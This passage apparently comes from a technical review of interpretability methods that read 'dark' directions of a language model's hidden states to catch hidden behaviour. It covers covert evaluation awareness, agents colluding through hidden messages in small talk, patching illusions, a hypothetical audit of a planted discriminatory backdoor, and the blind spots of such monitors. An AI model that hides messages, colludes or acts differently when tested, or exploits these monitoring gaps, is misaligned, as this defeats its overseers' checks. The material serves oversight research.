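In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict from the model's states whether the sign would appear. One method used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's states. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) just before the model begins to reason.

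| Benchmark | Best J-lens readout | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| BBH | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

These figures are probably optimistic because they come from the best of 22 J-lens readouts and ten probes. Anthropic's word list reached a median of only 0.53. On BBH, the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.97, so a method can score well there by detecting the wording.

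The label is also imperfect. The model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but to only 5% on HarmBench, a safety test. It seems to recognise exam-style questions better than safety tests.

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) reports stronger results. In its main scenarios, four copies of a model talk in public, and two may have private instructions to collude. Lens readings from before the agents replied contained words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in 86% of colluding DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents, compared with 33% of the same agents with honest instructions. Some of these words may simply reflect the private instructions.

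Molinari and Bettineschi also built a detector that needs no examples of collusion. For each concept, it takes the geometric mean of the concept's shares in two agents' J-space readings, then subtracts the average geometric mean for pairs made up of one of those agents and an outsider. If a concept makes up 9% of one agent's reading and 4% of the other's, the geometric mean is √(0.09 × 0.04) = 0.06. The pair scores 0.06 if the other two agents lack the concept, but would score zero if all four agents had equal shares.

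| Scenarios | New detector | Supervised probes |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.921 | 0.993 |
| Hidden messages in public talk | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Agents with different roles | 0.519 | 0.729 |

The detector assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, so it fails when they have different roles. With four agents, it can narrow the suspects down to two pairs but can't tell which pair is colluding.

Its second row comes from a card game in which one player uses small talk to tell another whether the card count is "negative", "neutral" or "hot". When Molinari and Bettineschi swapped the receiver's J-lens coordinates for "Negative" and "HOT", the receiver classified 57% of negative hands as hot, up from 2%. Random swaps had no such effect. The receiver had decoded the message into plain words, so the lens could detect it inside the model even though it was hidden from readers of the text.

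### When a patch activates a dormant pathway

Patching experiments give causal evidence, but they can mislead. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described one way this can happen. Suppose a model stores a feature along direction u, which no later block reads. A later block reads a perpendicular direction w, but the state's component along w is the same in every text. The feature therefore doesn't normally affect the output through either direction.

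Suppose an audit now swaps the component along v = (u + w)/√2, the direction halfway between u and w. If the component along u is −4 in the original text and 4 in the other, the two states differ by 8/√2 = 5.66 along v. The swap adds 5.66 times v to the original state, which moves it by 4 along u and 4 along w. The later block responds to the change along w, which never happens in normal use. The output therefore changes as if the model used the stored feature, even though the patch created that connection.

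In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion also covers sensible explanations, and that the practical examples resulted largely from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Swapping along u and w separately is a useful check. If neither swap has an effect but swapping along their combination does, the likely cause is a dormant pathway.

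The danger is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest patching effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* reduces it by choosing subspaces from the structure of the states before patching them. A dark swap also uses fixed directions, but it can still combine components that never occur together. For example, a neuron may add a visible and a dark component that always cancel, such as 3 and −3 in one text and −5 and 5 in another. Swapping the second text's dark component into the first gives 3 + 5 = 8, and the neuron becomes active.

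### A worked audit

A hypothetical model with 36 layers and a width of 4,096 recommends whether to approve loan applications. A test team has planted a message in it. At the token that ends the employer field, layer 10 adds 4 units along a dark direction m if the employer is on a secret list and subtracts 4 otherwise. An attention head in layer 24 reads this message, and the model then recommends declining applicants from the listed employers. The auditor knows only that some applicants with the same finances receive different recommendations. All applications use a form with fixed-length fields, so their tokens line up.

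**The projection.** The auditor computes the singular value decomposition of W_U, with the normalisation weights folded in, and puts the last 205 right singular vectors in a matrix V_d. The dark coordinates of a state h and its dark part are

c = V_dᵀ h  and  Ph = V_d c

Suppose each of a state's 4,096 coordinates normally varies with a standard deviation of 1, giving the state a length of about 64. The message raises the expected dark share from 0.224 to only

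√((205 + 16) / (4,096 + 16)) = 0.232

This increase is smaller than the share's normal variation of about 0.01, so a single state looks normal. The share is also the same for +4 and −4. The auditor therefore needs a swap test.

**The control.** The auditor collects 400 pairs of applications with the same finances but opposite decisions. The test swaps dark parts at the form's tokens, leaving out the first token and the answer position. It covers four layers at a time, from layer 4 to layer 31, which gives seven windows. These are the imagined results for layers 16 to 19:

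| Part swapped | Source | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dark part | application with the opposite decision | 248 of 400 (62%) |
| Dark part | application with the same decision | 12 of 400 (3%) |
| The 205 directions just above the dark cut | application with the opposite decision | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Loss-matched middle band | application with the opposite decision | 20 of 400 (5%) |

The second row measures general damage, since its source applications support the decision the model already made.

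Before running the test, the auditor decides that a result counts only if the dark swap beats the highest control by at least 10 percentage points, even at the lower end of the confidence interval. Because testing seven windows raises the risk of a false positive, the auditor uses a 99.3% interval instead of a 95% one. If the two rates are treated as independent, the difference is 57 points, with an interval from about 50 to 64, so the result passes. The windows from layer 8 to layer 23 also pass and the others do not, which shows roughly where the model writes and reads the message.

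To find the message, the auditor averages the dark coordinates at each token separately for approved and declined applications, then subtracts one average from the other. If the message differs in 300 of the 400 pairs, the resulting vector has a length of about 6 at the end of the employer field, where it points almost exactly along m. Elsewhere it is only noise, with a length of about 1.

On new applications, the auditor swaps only this direction and then only the other 204 directions. The first swap should change about as many decisions as the full dark swap, and the second should change few. The auditor also sorts unmodified applications by their coordinate along this direction. They form two groups, around −4 and 4, and the group around 4 contains only applications with employers on the list. The auditor then checks that the head in layer 24 responds to the coordinate in normal runs,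 which makes it unlikely that the swaps work through a dormant pathway.

**A negative result.** Suppose the dark swap had changed none of the 400 decisions. With 95% confidence, the true rate in similar pairs would be below about 3/400, or 0.75%. The auditor could conclude that dark content at these tokens and layers rarely determines the decision on its own. This would not rule out:

- a message that the model also stores in visible directions
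- a message at the answer position or in an untested layer
- a trigger missing from the sample. A random sample of 800 applications has only an 8% chance of including a trigger that occurs once in 10,000.

The test team can measure the method's sensitivity by planting weaker messages in other copies of the model. If the audit finds messages of length 4 but misses those of length 1, a negative result is no evidence that messages of length 1 are absent.

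### Changing the design

Developers could also make dark directions less useful or easier to inspect. Nobody appears to have tested the following changes as safety measures, so the drawbacks described here are partly guesses based on related experiments.

Training could penalise differences between W_U's singular values. If all the values were equal, no direction would be darker than another, but the model would lose its strong direction for common words, and intermediate results might disturb the prediction unless later layers erased them. The logit lens would also respond to every signal, but the signals could still be hard to understand because, with 128,000 tokens, a unit step might move each logit by only about 0.003 times the shared singular value. Training without dropout may be an easier way to raise the smallest values, but it would leave most of the 5% band as it is.

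A developer could give the model a declared scratch space by fixing 64 columns of W_U at zero. Auditors would know where to look, but the model could no longer use 1.6% of its width for direct predictions. It could still store information elsewhere, so the change would help only if training favored storing it in the declared space.

Removing the known functions of dark directions would leave fewer harmless explanations for what remains in them. Gated attention largely removes attention sinks, and in tests it improved perplexity, though it adds parameters and computation. Replacing the final normalisation's varying scale with a constant would disable entropy neurons, but it would probably also raise the loss slightly and make the model overconfident, as in the GPT-2 models of Baroni and colleagues.

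A stricter design would erase the dark part of every state at regular intervals, except at the first token. This would probably damage copying and the use of passages in Qwen3-8B, though retraining might restore both by moving the information into visible directions. The information may be no easier to interpret there.

Developers could also leave the model unchanged and record its dark coordinates for later inspection. At 16 bits each, 205 coordinates in each of 36 layers take up about 15 kilobytes per token, or 15 gigabytes for a million tokens. Storing this data may be affordable for investigating incidents, but it would be expensive for all of a popular model's traffic.
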